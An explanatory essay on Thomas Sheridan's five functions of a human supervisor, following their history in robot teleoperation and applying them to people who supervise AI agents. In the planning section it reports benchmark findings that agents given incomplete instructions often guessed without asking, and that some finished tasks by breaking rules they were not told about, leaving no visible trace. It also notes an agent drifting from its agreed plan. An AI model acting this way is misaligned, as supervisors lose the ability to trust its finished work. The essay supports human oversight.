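# The five functions of a human supervisor: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning

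## Supervisory control and the origin of the five functions

In supervisory control, a person gives a machine goals or instructions, the machine carries them out using its own sensors and actuators, and the person adjusts it from time to time. Airline pilots work this way while the autopilot flies, as do operators of power stations, chemical plants and undersea robots. The supervisor directs the machine and is responsible for the result, but no longer turns the valve or moves the rudder.

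Thomas B. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine while it runs, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. Sheridan and his colleagues developed this division over about twenty-five years, mostly while working on remote-controlled vehicles and robot arms. People have since begun to supervise AI agents, which are systems that use a language model, the software behind chatbots, to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

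### The staff analogy

The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with an office. A supervisor gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff then summarize what happened for the supervisor. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop convened by the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) put a computer in the staff's place. The computer turns general commands into detailed ones and condenses the information it sends back to the supervisor. The analogy also explains why some machines need more attention than others, since a supervisor can be less involved when the staff are more intelligent.

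The supervisor needs the summaries because a complex system that acts partly on its own produces more events than one person can follow. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the supervisor might not be able to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. They therefore want a system to show only what a particular decision requires, in the form that is easiest to understand, to raise an alert when something fails, and to suggest courses of action or at least set out their likely results. However, the supervisor sees the process only through the computer, so a bad summary can hide the fact that the process is going badly.

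Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one, which can look alike to the supervisor. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the state of the world, acting on it, sensing the effect and acting again, as a thermostat does with a heater. Because the computer can respond to new information by itself, the supervisor need only give it a blanket authorization and adjust it occasionally. In the broad sense, the computer only has to expand a short command into many detailed actions or combine masses of data into one display, even if it never checks the effect of what it did. A garden sprinkler on a timer fits only the broad sense, since it waters the lawn even in the rain.

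Their simplest example is a lift with an attendant. The door closes automatically, but when the attendant sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open", it reverses. The machine is a set of relays and the attendant communicates with it through one button, yet the attendant is still watching an automatic process, judging it and overriding it. Planning and teaching are absent only because engineers finished both when they wired the relays.

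### Why operators gave up direct control

Direct control is the opposite arrangement: the person commands every movement or step, and no machine decides anything in between. Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman*, a 1979 report on a computer-assisted robot arm for undersea work, contrasts the two arrangements for a remote manipulator. Under direct control, the operator's signals go straight to the arm and the sensor readings come straight back. Under supervisory control, the signals pass through a computer near the operator to a second computer near the arm, usually as a coded instruction that stands for many movements. The remote computer interprets the instruction, acts on what its own sensors pick up, and returns only the information the operator needs to supervise.

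The original reason for the second computer was delay. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth sees an arm there move late. A cautious operator moves the arm a little, stops, waits for the picture, and moves it again. Transmitting the arm's contact forces to the control stick makes matters worse, because a delayed push on the operator's hand can make the whole system unstable. In 1967, William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the operator instead direct a subordinate computer at the far end. A command such as "advance until you touch the rock, then close the gripper" needs one trip in each direction, and the remote computer handles the quick reactions in between. Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that this helps even without delay, since a machine can react faster than a distant person to an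 imminent collision or a slipping object.

Undersea vehicles could lose their communication link altogether, and murky water could blind their cameras. Brooks and Sheridan wanted a vehicle that could then continue the task, stop, or return to the surface without being told.

They also tested whether supervisory control helped when there was no delay and visibility was good. Their operators fetched and returned tools, removed nuts, took samples, turned valves and dug, under several kinds of manual control and under supervisory control. Supervisory control could still improve on every form of manual control except a master/slave arm with force feedback, in which the operator moves a replica of the remote arm and feels the forces the remote arm meets. Supervisory control therefore helps most when the operator has a poor sense of the work, and direct control can match it when that sense is rich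 enough.

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history that ends in 1985, presents the move from manual to supervisory control as gradual. The operator first works on the task by hand, then through displays and controls. Later a computer processes the information coming up and the commands going down, then also answers questions and runs the task by itself for short periods. Next, designers separate the computer that deals with the person from the computer that deals with the task, and finally one person looks after several processes at once. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour at that point as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". Existing research on how people steer and track explained little of this behaviour, and the list of functions was an attempt to describe it.

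### How the list formed

The five functions began as a way of sorting the commands an operator gives a computer. In 1978 Sheridan's group at MIT named four roles an operator might be playing when giving a command: planning (looking something up in the computer's memory, or trying out an action on a model), ordering an action, monitoring it while making adjustments, and intervening to take direct manual control.

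A year later, Brooks and Sheridan based a list of five verbs on the ordinary human supervisor, ending with "trust". The list that has lasted appeared in 1984, when Sheridan and Hennessy described a five-step cycle ending in learning. The number of functions still varied after that. Sheridan's 1984 report for the US Office of Naval Research, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six items, as does his history of the field. *Automation*, a short undated essay by Sheridan, also lists six, adding diagnosis. He settled on the present five names in his 1992 book on telerobotics, and *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a set of reading notes, lists the same five from his 2021 handbook chapter.

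| Version | The supervisor's work |
|---|---|
| Sheridan's MIT group, 1978 | planning, ordering, monitoring, intervening |
| Brooks and Sheridan, 1979 | plan, teach, monitor, correct, trust |
| Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984 | plan, instruct, monitor, intervene, learn |
| Sheridan, naval research report, 1984 | plan, teach, monitor, discover failure or completion, intervene, learn |
| Sheridan, history up to 1985 | plan, teach, monitor, detect and diagnose failures, take over control, learn |
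| Sheridan's book, 1992 | plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn |
| Sheridan, undated essay | planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening, learning |

Writers often credit the five functions to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is known for its ten-level scale of automation, a separate classification of how much the machine decides. That credit looks doubtful, because the report's abstract mentions the relative roles of human and computer and models of supervisory control, but doesn't list the five functions. The same group was working with four roles that year, and learning was not among them. Sheridan and Hennessy attribute the five-step cycle to a paper that Sheridan published in 1984. This evidence suggests that most of the functions date from the late 1970s and the complete set from 1984.

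Some of the changes in wording mean little. Sheridan used "teach", "instruct" and "program" for the same function, in no particular order, and in 1984 he named it twice with different words. "Ordering" is a little narrower than the other terms, because a supervisor can only order what the subordinate already knows how to do. Brooks and Sheridan also had in mind teaching subordinates the proper method.

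The change from "correct" to "intervene" matters more. A supervisor who corrects subordinates leaves them at their work. Sheridan and Hennessy split this duty, moving minor adjustments into the monitoring step and using "intervening" to mean bypassing the automatic controller when necessary. The extra item in the lists of six falls between these two steps, after the supervisor sees that something is wrong and before they act on it.

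Trust is the only item in the 1979 list that disappeared. It meant relying on the subordinate to do the job as directed, without continuous assistance. Sheridan and Hennessy still discuss trust, but as a condition of supervisory control rather than a step in it. They argue that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whatever its real merits. An operator who doubts the lower levels of the system will spend extra time checking them, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which some relatively inexperienced operators chose to hand a task to a computer algorithm, although readily available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

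Learning plausibly replaced trust because it is an activity, whereas trust is a state of mind that nobody can adopt to the right degree on instruction. A supervisor can study how the machine did last time, and Sheridan and Hennessy expect trust to become more appropriate with experience, provided that the system gives reasonable feedback. Learning also leads back into planning, which turns the list into a cycle (they draw it as three nested loops, the fastest around monitoring). The 1979 list included a word for the decision to leave the machine alone. In the later lists, that decision has no separate place and falls partly to planning, where the supervisor chooses what to hand over, and partly to monitoring, where the supervisor chooses how often to look.

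### The five functions defined

The working definitions below are broad enough to cover both a robot arm and software. Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 definitions, written with industrial processes in mind, appear beside them for comparison.

- Planning is deciding, before the machine starts, what it should do, within what limits, and what counts as success. In 1984 it was deciding what to instruct the computer to control automatically and when to shut down.
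- Teaching is putting the plan into a form that the machine can carry out. The 1984 term was instructing: programming the computer to do or start certain things automatically, or to stop actions that are complete or abnormal.
- Monitoring is observing the machine while it works, in order to judge whether it is doing what the supervisor intended. The 1984 definition also covers adjusting the set points of the automatic controllers (the target values they try to hold) while they keep running.
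- Intervening is interrupting the automatic process to stop it, redirect it or take the work over. In 1984 it meant breaking into the control loop to change tasks, to handle an emergency by hand, or to do maintenance and repair.
- Learning is the supervisor's use of past runs to plan and supervise better. The 1984 version is nearly the same: gleaning from experience what better planning, or any other supervisory function, requires.

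The 1984 definition and the working definition differ mainly on small corrections. Under the 1984 definition, an operator who raises a temperature target by two degrees while the plant keeps running is monitoring. The working definition counts looking as monitoring and any interruption, however brief, as intervening.

Each function on this list is work that must be done, but the human supervisor does not always do all of it. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a nuclear power plant. In an extreme emergency, electronics trigger the main safety systems automatically, and the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions. When a failure is less threatening, the supervisor manages it entirely. Sheridan also did not regard the list as a theory of how supervisors behave. In *Automation* he says that even with this breakdown it is difficult to understand the proper human role in each context,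 and he compares modelling the supervisor to modelling "management".

### AI agents, for readers who have not used one

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. With a chatbot, the person types a question, reads the answer and does any resulting work themselves. An AI agent adds a second program that gives the model tools, such as ones for opening files, running commands and loading web pages. The model can then output a request to use a tool. The second program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then produces its next step. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message or the person stops it.

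Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the checkout page rejects valid postcodes. The agent searches the project's files, opens the one that checks addresses, changes a line and runs the project's tests. One test fails. The model receives the error message, the agent changes the line again, the tests pass, and the owner gets a paragraph explaining the repair. This is supervisory control in the strict sense, because the agent uses its tools as both sensors and effectors and acts on the effect of its last action without further instruction from the owner. Like the supervisor in the staff analogy, the owner gives a general direction and receives a summary.

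The trace is the record of the agent's steps behind the summary. It includes the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the agent displays. The supervisor can usually watch the trace as it grows or open it afterwards. The trace for the postcode repair might fill a screen or two, but a job that runs for hours can leave hundreds of steps, far more than most people will read.

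Many agents show a permission prompt before certain actions, such as deleting a folder, sending an email or installing software, and wait for the supervisor to approve or refuse. Most products also let the supervisor approve a whole class of actions in advance, which reduces the number of prompts. The lift, by contrast, did not wait for approval, and its door closed unless the attendant pressed a button.

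The last item is the instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each task. In software projects it is often called AGENTS.md and sits in the project's main folder. A typical one explains in ordinary language how to run the tests, which conventions the code follows and which files the agent must leave alone. An agent that starts afresh each time will repeat a mistake unless something it reads rules the mistake out. If the shop owner notices that the agent keeps editing a file that another program overwrites every night, adding one sentence to the instruction file can prevent it. The sentence does not change the language model itself. That takes training, which the model's developer does beforehand on large amounts of data. In Sheridan's terms, the owner has learned from the agent's mistake and then taught the agent by adding the sentence.

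## Planning: deciding what to delegate and what counts as success

Planning ends in a decision, and teaching puts that decision into a form the machine can carry out. The two often happen in the same minute, and developers who use AI agents tend to merge them, but either can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose the shop owner wants the agent to repair the postcode check and leave the pricing code alone. If the owner types only "fix the postcode check", the plan was complete but the agent received only half of it. An owner who clearly instructs the agent to repair the wrong page has made a planning mistake, even though the teaching was good.

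Sheridan and Hennessy treat setting subgoals as part of planning. They conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because a person must still be able to set subgoals. A thermostat, for example, can control when the heater runs, but a person has to decide how warm the room should be.

### The mental work

Sheridan's 1984 report for the Office of Naval Research lists five mental activities a supervisor must perform: discovering how things work, determining what is wanted, handling vague concepts, combining evidence with confidence, and deciding what to do. The supervisor does much of this work before the machine starts.

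A supervisor who understands the process can try options mentally and discard those that look bad, while one who doesn't can only try them on the process and see what happens. Sheridan takes an account of this from Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, who studied how people make sense of simple electrical and mechanical devices. People work out what the parts are and how they connect, form a rough model of what causes what, and then run the model in their heads. A good model is consistent with itself and with the facts, and holds across many situations. Running it also helps a planner foresee failures, but Sheridan cites William Rouse's finding that people hunting for a fault look for evidence that confirms their guess and pay little attention to evidence against it. A planner with the same habit would rehearse the ways a plan could work and neglect the ways it could fail.

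Determining what is wanted is hard. Engineers who optimize a system start with an objective function, a formula that scores every outcome and sets how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another. Sheridan says that such a formula seldom exists for real people and real processes, where "to talk of optimal control is mostly nonsense". Some methods try to derive the formula by asking people to choose between lotteries, such as one with a 70% chance of outcome A and a 30% chance of outcome B, and another with an even chance of outcome C or D. Sheridan calls many of these methods rigorous in theory and disastrous in practice, because people struggle to answer questions about situations far from what they want.

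His alternative is "satisficing", which he takes from James March and Herbert Simon. The person looks for a result good enough that they are satisfied they couldn't do much better. The report describes a computer aid for this by Andrzej Wierzbicki. The user names a result to aim for, says which changes would be improvements and roughly how much each matters, and the computer returns the best achievable result near that aim. The user then tries another aim, and never has to compare outcomes that are impossible or unwanted. One of Sheridan's students was building a version for bringing a large ship into position, where time, energy, straying from the ideal path and missing the ideal final position all trade off against one another. An operator might ask for a fast arrival on little fuel, see how far off position the ship would end up, and decide to allow more time.

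Supervisors have to consider what their bosses and colleagues want and what regulations require, which may differ from their own wishes. They may also have to work out the goal themselves. In an essay for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan says that specialists in his field used to receive performance criteria from others or find them obvious, but will now have to infer them on the spot.

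People think in categories with blurred edges, such as "small" and "large", and Sheridan objects that such terms may not rule anything out. For example, someone who plans to "tidy up the old orders" still has to decide whether an order from last March is old.

Planning also includes setting limits, which are things the machine must not do, and stopping conditions, which define when it should give up or hand the task back. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers based their limits on failures they had met or could imagine. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another admitted to using the default settings and not having looked far into changing them.

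### When delegation pays

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan gave their robot arm the well-defined subtasks and left the unpredictable parts to the operator. That rule is harder to apply to an AI agent, which will accept an ill-defined task and usually produce something. The supervisor has to ask whether the task is worth delegating.

Suppose a job takes the supervisor 60 minutes by hand. Planning it, teaching it to an agent and checking the result take 20 minutes. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a failed run takes the supervisor 50 minutes to repair. The expected time for delegating is 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 minutes, half the time the job takes by hand.

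This assumes that the supervisor notices every failure. Suppose the supervisor misses half of them, and each missed failure takes 500 minutes to deal with later, when a customer finds it or other work has come to depend on it. The expected time becomes 20 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 500) = 75 minutes. Delegating no longer saves time, even though the agent is as good as before.

In general, if *S* is the supervisor's time on every run, *p* the chance of success, *u* the share of failures that go unnoticed, *R* the cost of repairing a noticed failure and *H* the cost of an unnoticed one, then

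expected cost = *S* + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *u*) × *R* + *u* × *H*].

When the supervisor catches every failure, delegating beats 60 minutes of manual work as long as the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. When half the failures go unnoticed, the agent has to succeed more than about 85% of the time. At an 80% success rate, the supervisor has to catch at least two thirds of the failures for delegation to break even.

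The figures in the example are invented, and a real supervisor has to estimate them. Sheridan points out that nine heads in ten tosses suggest a coin that favours heads nine to one, but the sample is small, so a sensible person would shift the estimate towards even odds. Ten runs of an agent are likewise too few to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one, and in the example that difference decides whether to delegate at all. The estimate is also biased, because unnoticed failures look like successes. The supervisor in the example sees a success rate of 90%, calculates an expected time of 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 25 minutes, and keeps delegating when the true figure is 75.

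Expected cost is also a poor guide for some tasks, because it averages over outcomes. If the worst failure is a deleted customer database, the supervisor may reasonably refuse to delegate even when the expected cost looks low, or may delegate only after removing the agent's permission to delete.

### Trying the plan first

Mental rehearsal has limits, and in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* Sheridan proposed rehearsing on a computer. His planning simulator was meant for robots in space, where a bad manoeuvre wastes scarce resources. The operator tries out commands on a model of the vehicle or arm while the real one stays idle, revises them, and sends them to the real machine only when satisfied. The simulator could also follow the real machine's movements, so that each trial would start from the current situation. Sheridan saw no general answer to what operators should control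 by hand and what they should delegate, but he thought the simulator might help them find out for a particular task. Graphics computers of the time, however, struggled to simulate an arm, a hand and the object it was handling fast enough to be useful.

Many AI agents offer something that looks similar, since the supervisor can ask for a written plan before the agent changes anything. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used such plans heavily. They argued with the agent over details, such as why the plan had two classes instead of one. They refined the plan over several rounds and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they meant.

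Like the simulator, a written plan makes mistakes easy to correct, but it describes what the agent is supposed to do, while the simulator calculates what the commands would do. "Update the address check, then run the tests" can be a sensible plan and still lock out every customer with a foreign address. A plan is better at exposing a misunderstanding of the goal, because the supervisor can see at once if the agent has the wrong page in mind.

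The agent may also depart from its plan. Several of the developers judged finished work by the quality of the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Yet one of them had watched an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, make a different one elsewhere.

The closest equivalent of Sheridan's simulator is to have the agent do the whole job on a copy of the project, so the supervisor can inspect the result before applying it to the original. This is easy with files but much harder with an email to four thousand customers, because the supervisor can preview the text but not the replies.

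### What agents do with an incomplete plan

If the supervisor leaves something out, an agent could in principle notice and ask. Researchers have tested this by removing information from complete tasks.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six versions of each of 48 computer tasks for *AM-Bench*, each leaving the goal, the context (such as which file or data source to use) or the constraints vague or missing. They did 20,160 runs across five models and four harnesses (the programs that run a model's tool calls). A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and respected its original constraints. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

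| What the instructions lacked | Success, detail vague | Success, detail missing | Estimate if questions were answered (vague / missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 31.6% / 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 34.4% / 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% / 3.2% |

The figures for goals are low partly because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as a failure. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This adjustment raises success most when the goal is missing, but success there is still less than half its normal level, mainly because most agents never asked.

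The zero for missing constraints is partly due to the study's design. The researchers gave the agents access to tools that broke the task's rules, then scored them against rules they had never seen. This is a harsh test of the agents, but a supervisor who forgets to mention a rule creates the same situation. Agents finished 77.5% of these runs, about the same as with complete instructions, and every finished run had broken a rule. The finished product may show no sign of this, so, as in the delegation example, the failure can go unnoticed even though the supervisor caused it while planning.

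A model that does well with complete instructions can still have this problem. The two OpenAI models in the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest of the five, on average, when something was vague or missing.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did let agents ask for missing information. They removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions, and added a simulated user who knew the missing details. On one benchmark, which tests the use of many different tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete ones, and 78% when it could ask. A typical user would see a smaller drop, because the researchers kept only tasks that the reference models could solve and chose half of the incomplete versions because agents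 always failed them. The partial recovery is more informative, since agents mostly fell short of their original scores even when they could ask the simulated user.

The two experiments seem to disagree about vagueness. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more damage than leaving the detail out, because agents confidently guessed wrong, whereas a missing detail might have prompted a question. Huang and colleagues found missing details worse than vague ones in every category. But they estimate that when agents' questions are answered, a missing goal leads to better results than a vague one, which resolves much of the disagreement about goals. Missing context and constraints remain worse than vague ones.

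How often agents ask questions varies widely. In the experiments of Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials on one benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on another. Huang and colleagues found average rates between 8.5% and 10.7% in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, and the harness mattered more than the model. Newer models do not reliably ask more often. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks.

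The questions are often poor. Of the 609 questions the models asked in that test, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes simulated science tasks from which the researchers removed the rule for sorting results into boxes. In the failures they inspected, the agent picked a box without asking for the rule. The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software repair, treats this as a separate requirement, because the person who reports a bug may know what went wrong on the screen but nothing about the code.

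Supervisors can influence how often an agent asks questions by telling it how available they are, so their availability belongs in the plan. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some trials that the user was waiting to answer, and in others that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the busy executive, the number of questions fell from 266 to 124, and the improvement from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. Fewer than half the questions produced about two thirds of the benefit, which could suit a supervisor with several agents running.

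### Does more planning save supervision later?

The developers in the interviews thought so. They put effort into plans to avoid reviewing and repairing bad work afterwards, and one said it was better to settle a design up front than to change code later. Some had found that they couldn't steer an agent back once it had gone wrong, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. But these are the impressions of 17 people, 12 of them at one company, who mostly gave their agents small tasks, and nobody measured the time they saved.

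In the bad case of the delegation example, half the failures go unnoticed and delegating takes 75 minutes on average. If ten more minutes of planning raise the success rate from 80% to 90%, the average falls to 30 + 0.1 × 275 = 57.5 minutes, and delegation is just about worthwhile again. If the supervisor instead spends the ten minutes on checking and catches nine failures in ten, the average falls further, to 30 + 0.2 × 95 = 49 minutes. Doing both takes 49.5 minutes. On these rough numbers, planning saves later work, but the same minutes could go to checking, and a supervisor who already checks well gains little from a more elaborate plan. Other numbers would give a different ranking.

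The more basic objection is that some goals become clear only when the supervisor sees a result. Sheridan's supervisor satisfices because they typically don't know what is achievable, and so can't say beforehand what they want most. The experiments on incomplete instructions don't test this case. Each began with a complete task and deleted part of it, so the missing answer always existed. A person who wants "a nicer checkout page" may have no answer to give, however good the agent's question is.

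An informal experiment by Leon Charny, which Sheridan reports, suggests a compromise. An operator had to find the most rewarding path across a grid in which brighter points were worth more. People couldn't spot the best path by eye, though the researchers had thought they might. Results were much better when the operator marked a few points for the path to pass through and the computer calculated the best route between them. Sheridan expected that the operator might then find the route foolish, or notice that it broke a constraint they had taken for granted, and that one or two more rounds would improve it considerably.

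Developers do something similar when they break a job into small pieces and look at each result before planning the next piece. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why the developers rarely watched their agents work. But every new version needs another review, and an agent asked to fix one thing may change others.

The objection applies much more strongly to goals than to limits. The shop owner may need to see two or three checkout pages before knowing which is best, and when an agent can draft one in minutes, looking takes less effort than thinking it all out. But the owner knows beforehand that the agent must not touch real customer accounts, and can't tell from a finished page whether it did. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted operations and data access first, because agents rarely ask about unclear constraints.

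## Teaching a machine by demonstration and command

To turn a plan into instructions a robot can carry out, factory workers often use a teach pendant, a hand-held control box with a screen and direction keys, connected to the robot's controller. The worker switches the robot to a slow teaching mode and holds a safety switch half-pressed, which stops the arm if they let go or clench their hand. They drive the arm to the first point with the keys, check by eye that the tool is in the right place, and press a key to record it. The controller stores the angles of the joints or the equivalent position of the tool. The worker repeats this for each point, sets the speed between points, and inserts instructions such as closing the gripper or waiting for a signal from the conveyor. After a slow trial run and a few corrections, the robot repeats the sequence at working speed.

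The robot goes to the recorded point whether or not anything is there. Factories deal with this by clamping each part so that it is always in the same place. Brooks and Sheridan thought this reliance on fixed positions explained why many computer-controlled arms failed outside the factory, where the action is known in advance but the location is not.

### Positions in space and positions on an object

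Brooks and Sheridan distinguish absolute tasks from relative ones with the example of a person entering a dark living room. Turning on the wall switch is absolute, because the switch is always in the same place relative to the door and the person can reach for it without looking. Turning on the table lamp is relative, because somebody may have moved it during the day. The person has to find the lamp first, although turning it on then takes the same motion. On their undersea vehicle, fetching a tool was absolute because the tool rack was fixed to the vehicle, while removing a nut was relative because the nut could be anywhere.

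A supervisor can still teach a relative task once and reuse it, because its positions keep the same relationship to one another. Suppose a robot hand holds a spanner 20 cm from the centre of a nut and makes a quarter turn anticlockwise. If the hand starts to the left of the nut, it ends up below it. If it starts above the nut, it ends up to the left. The hand moves in a different direction across the room each time, but for someone standing at its starting point and facing the nut, it finishes 20 cm forward and 20 cm to the right in both cases.

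The computer therefore stores each later position relative to the first. Let *A* be the position of the hand when teaching began and *P* a later position, each written as a matrix (a table of numbers giving both location and orientation). The computer stores *A*⁻¹*P*. If the hand starts the next job at *B*, the computer sends it to *BA*⁻¹*P*.

The computer still needs *B*, so somebody has to find the nut. Brooks and Sheridan judged that image processing was too complicated, unreliable and expensive for this, and would remain so for many years. Instead, they had the operator move the hand to the nut and press a button, after which the computer took over.

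In undersea work, currents can also push the vehicle around during a job, so the object may move relative to it. Doelling (1981), in *Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research*, reports an MIT experiment in which the work sat on a table that moved back and forth in three dimensions. When the computer compensated for the table's movement, operators finished most tasks much faster, though valve turning did not noticeably improve.

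### Showing and saying

A supervisor can show a machine what to do, for example by moving a replica of the robot's arm in a way that resembles the desired movement. The supervisor can also tell it what to do, for example by pressing a key marked "grasp", which is linked to the action only by convention. Brooks and Sheridan call the first kind of command analogic and the second symbolic, and cite William Verplank's suggestion that the best system would use both.

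Demonstration is an easy way to show a machine the exact angle of a hand on a nut, which is tedious to describe in numbers. Commands are better for conveying conditions, because a demonstration contains only what happened on that occasion. For example, an operator who pulls on a nut, feels it give and lifts it away has not shown the machine what to do if the nut stays tight.

The teach pendant already combines demonstration and command, since the worker shows the points and says what to do between them. SUPERMAN, the system that Brooks and Sheridan built at MIT in the late 1970s, combined them more thoroughly. The operator moved the arm to a position and pressed a button to record it as a point either to stop at or to pass through. Other buttons stood for actions, tests and jumps to another line of the program, and a dial set amounts such as grip strength. The operator could also record a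 continuous movement, which the computer sampled ten times a second.

### The nut program

The program for removing a nut has fourteen commands, which come down to eight steps:

1. Declare the program relative, so that its positions count from wherever the hand is when the program starts.
2. Mark this place as label 1. Put the hand on the nut and record the position.
3. Grip with a force of 200, in the machine's own units.
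4. Turn the hand 180 degrees and record the position.
5. Pull back 300 units, in the direction that would draw the nut off its bolt.
6. If the force resisting the pull is more than 100, go to label 2. Otherwise go to label 3.
7. Label 2: move the hand forward again by 300 units, open it, and go back to label 1.
8. Label 3: stop. The nut is off.

When the program returns to label 1, the open hand goes back to the first recorded position, undoing its half turn, and grips the nut again, much as a person does with a spanner in a tight corner. When the nut comes free, the hand is still holding it.

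A second, shorter program then puts the nut in a box. It is absolute because the box never moves relative to the arm. The hand passes over the edge of the box, stops above the centre, opens, and leaves the way it came. The operator can join the two programs and assign them to one button, after which removing a nut takes one positioning movement and one press.

The buttons are easy to learn. Most of what the worker has to know is about nuts and arms: which way the nut turns, that a wrist can't turn forever, and that pulling is a good way to find out whether a nut is loose. The worker must also choose the threshold of 100. If it is too low, the computer will mistake a little friction for a thread that still holds, and the arm will keep turning a nut that is already off. If it is too high, the computer will treat a nut that is still on its thread as free, and the arm will try to carry it to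 the box. Neither the demonstration nor the command language supplies this number, so the worker has to get it from experience or by trying the program, which SUPERMAN allowed them to run one command at a time.

The worker also has to think of what could go wrong. The nut program has no step for a nut that is rusted in place, although the system did protect the arm by stopping it when the forces on its joints became too high. The program for fitting a bolt checks for two problems. It turns the bolt once, and too much twisting force means that the threads have crossed. It then pulls back, and too little resistance means that the threads haven't engaged. If both tests pass, it keeps turning until the bolt is tight.

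One command let a program correct its own stored positions. If the tool rack had shifted slightly, the program for fetching tools could record where the hand had found the tool and go there next time. Because this changed the program permanently, Brooks and Sheridan advised using the command with discretion.

### The comparison with manual control

An experiment compared SUPERMAN with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, from fetching a tool to digging. In two of the manual modes, the operator set the arm's speed with on/off switches or a joystick. In the other two, the operator moved a replica arm, with or without force feedback. Operators saw the work through one or two television cameras.

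The full design needed 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan cut this to 680, partly by calculating some results instead of measuring them. For the nut and the valve, they added the computer's time for the rest of the job, which hardly varied, to the time a person needed to reach the object by hand.

Only seven subjects took part. One was Brooks, who had more than 200 hours of practice and knew the system very well. Four others had about 20 hours of training each, and two had three hours. No task had more than three subjects, and the valve and digging tasks had one each, so individual differences could strongly affect the results. One trainee was faster than the expert after five minutes of practice and made fewer errors.

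Overall, the replica arm with force feedback was the only kind of manual control faster than supervisory control. The difference was small, and Brooks and Sheridan found the arm more prone to error. The results for individual tasks were more mixed.

| Task | Subjects | Manual control that was faster than supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | 3 | replica arm with force feedback |
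| Returning a tool | 3 | replica arm with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | 3 | replica arm with force feedback |
| Sorting thirteen blocks into two buckets | 3 | replica arm, with or without force feedback |
| Operating a valve | 1 | none with one camera; replica arm with force feedback with two |
| Digging | 1 | replica arm, with or without force feedback |

Picking up blocks and digging consist mostly of quick, approximate movements, and an operator gains little from feeling the forces. The largest gains from supervisory control came in fetching and returning tools, where the operator only had to press a button. Untrained operators gained more than trained ones, perhaps because the program supplies some of the skill they lack.

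Supervisory control generally reduced errors too, but its advantage over the replica arm was sometimes small. Brooks and Sheridan doubted that the advantage in fetching tools was statistically supportable. Supervisory control also introduced a new error in the sorting task, where subjects occasionally pressed the wrong button and the arm delivered the block to the wrong bucket.

In principle, the replica arm should not have done better, since a computer could copy the operator's best movement exactly. In practice, SUPERMAN lost time on calculation and moved stiffly, while the operators moved fluidly and adapted as they went. Brooks and Sheridan expected a delay or a poor picture to favour supervisory control more strongly, but had not tested this. They noted afterwards that subjects had complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests, but had done the supervisory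 runs back to back. They did not measure fatigue.

The more serious limitation is that the times for supervisory runs left out the time someone had spent writing the program. They included only the time to bring the hand to the object and the time for the computer to do the job. The omission hardly matters for a job that the arm will do hundreds of times, but it could reverse the result for a job it will do once.

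### What teaching costs

Perceptronics, a Californian firm, measured the effort of teaching a robot arm in experiments for the US Office of Naval Research. *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980) describes the firm's language for controlling the arm. The operator enters each command on a special keyboard as a short sentence, usually a verb, a noun, a number and an end key, as in "go to point 8, do". The operator can store ten points, ten paths and ten chains, which are sequences of commands that may include other chains. The limit of ten kept commands short and avoided overloading the operator's memory.

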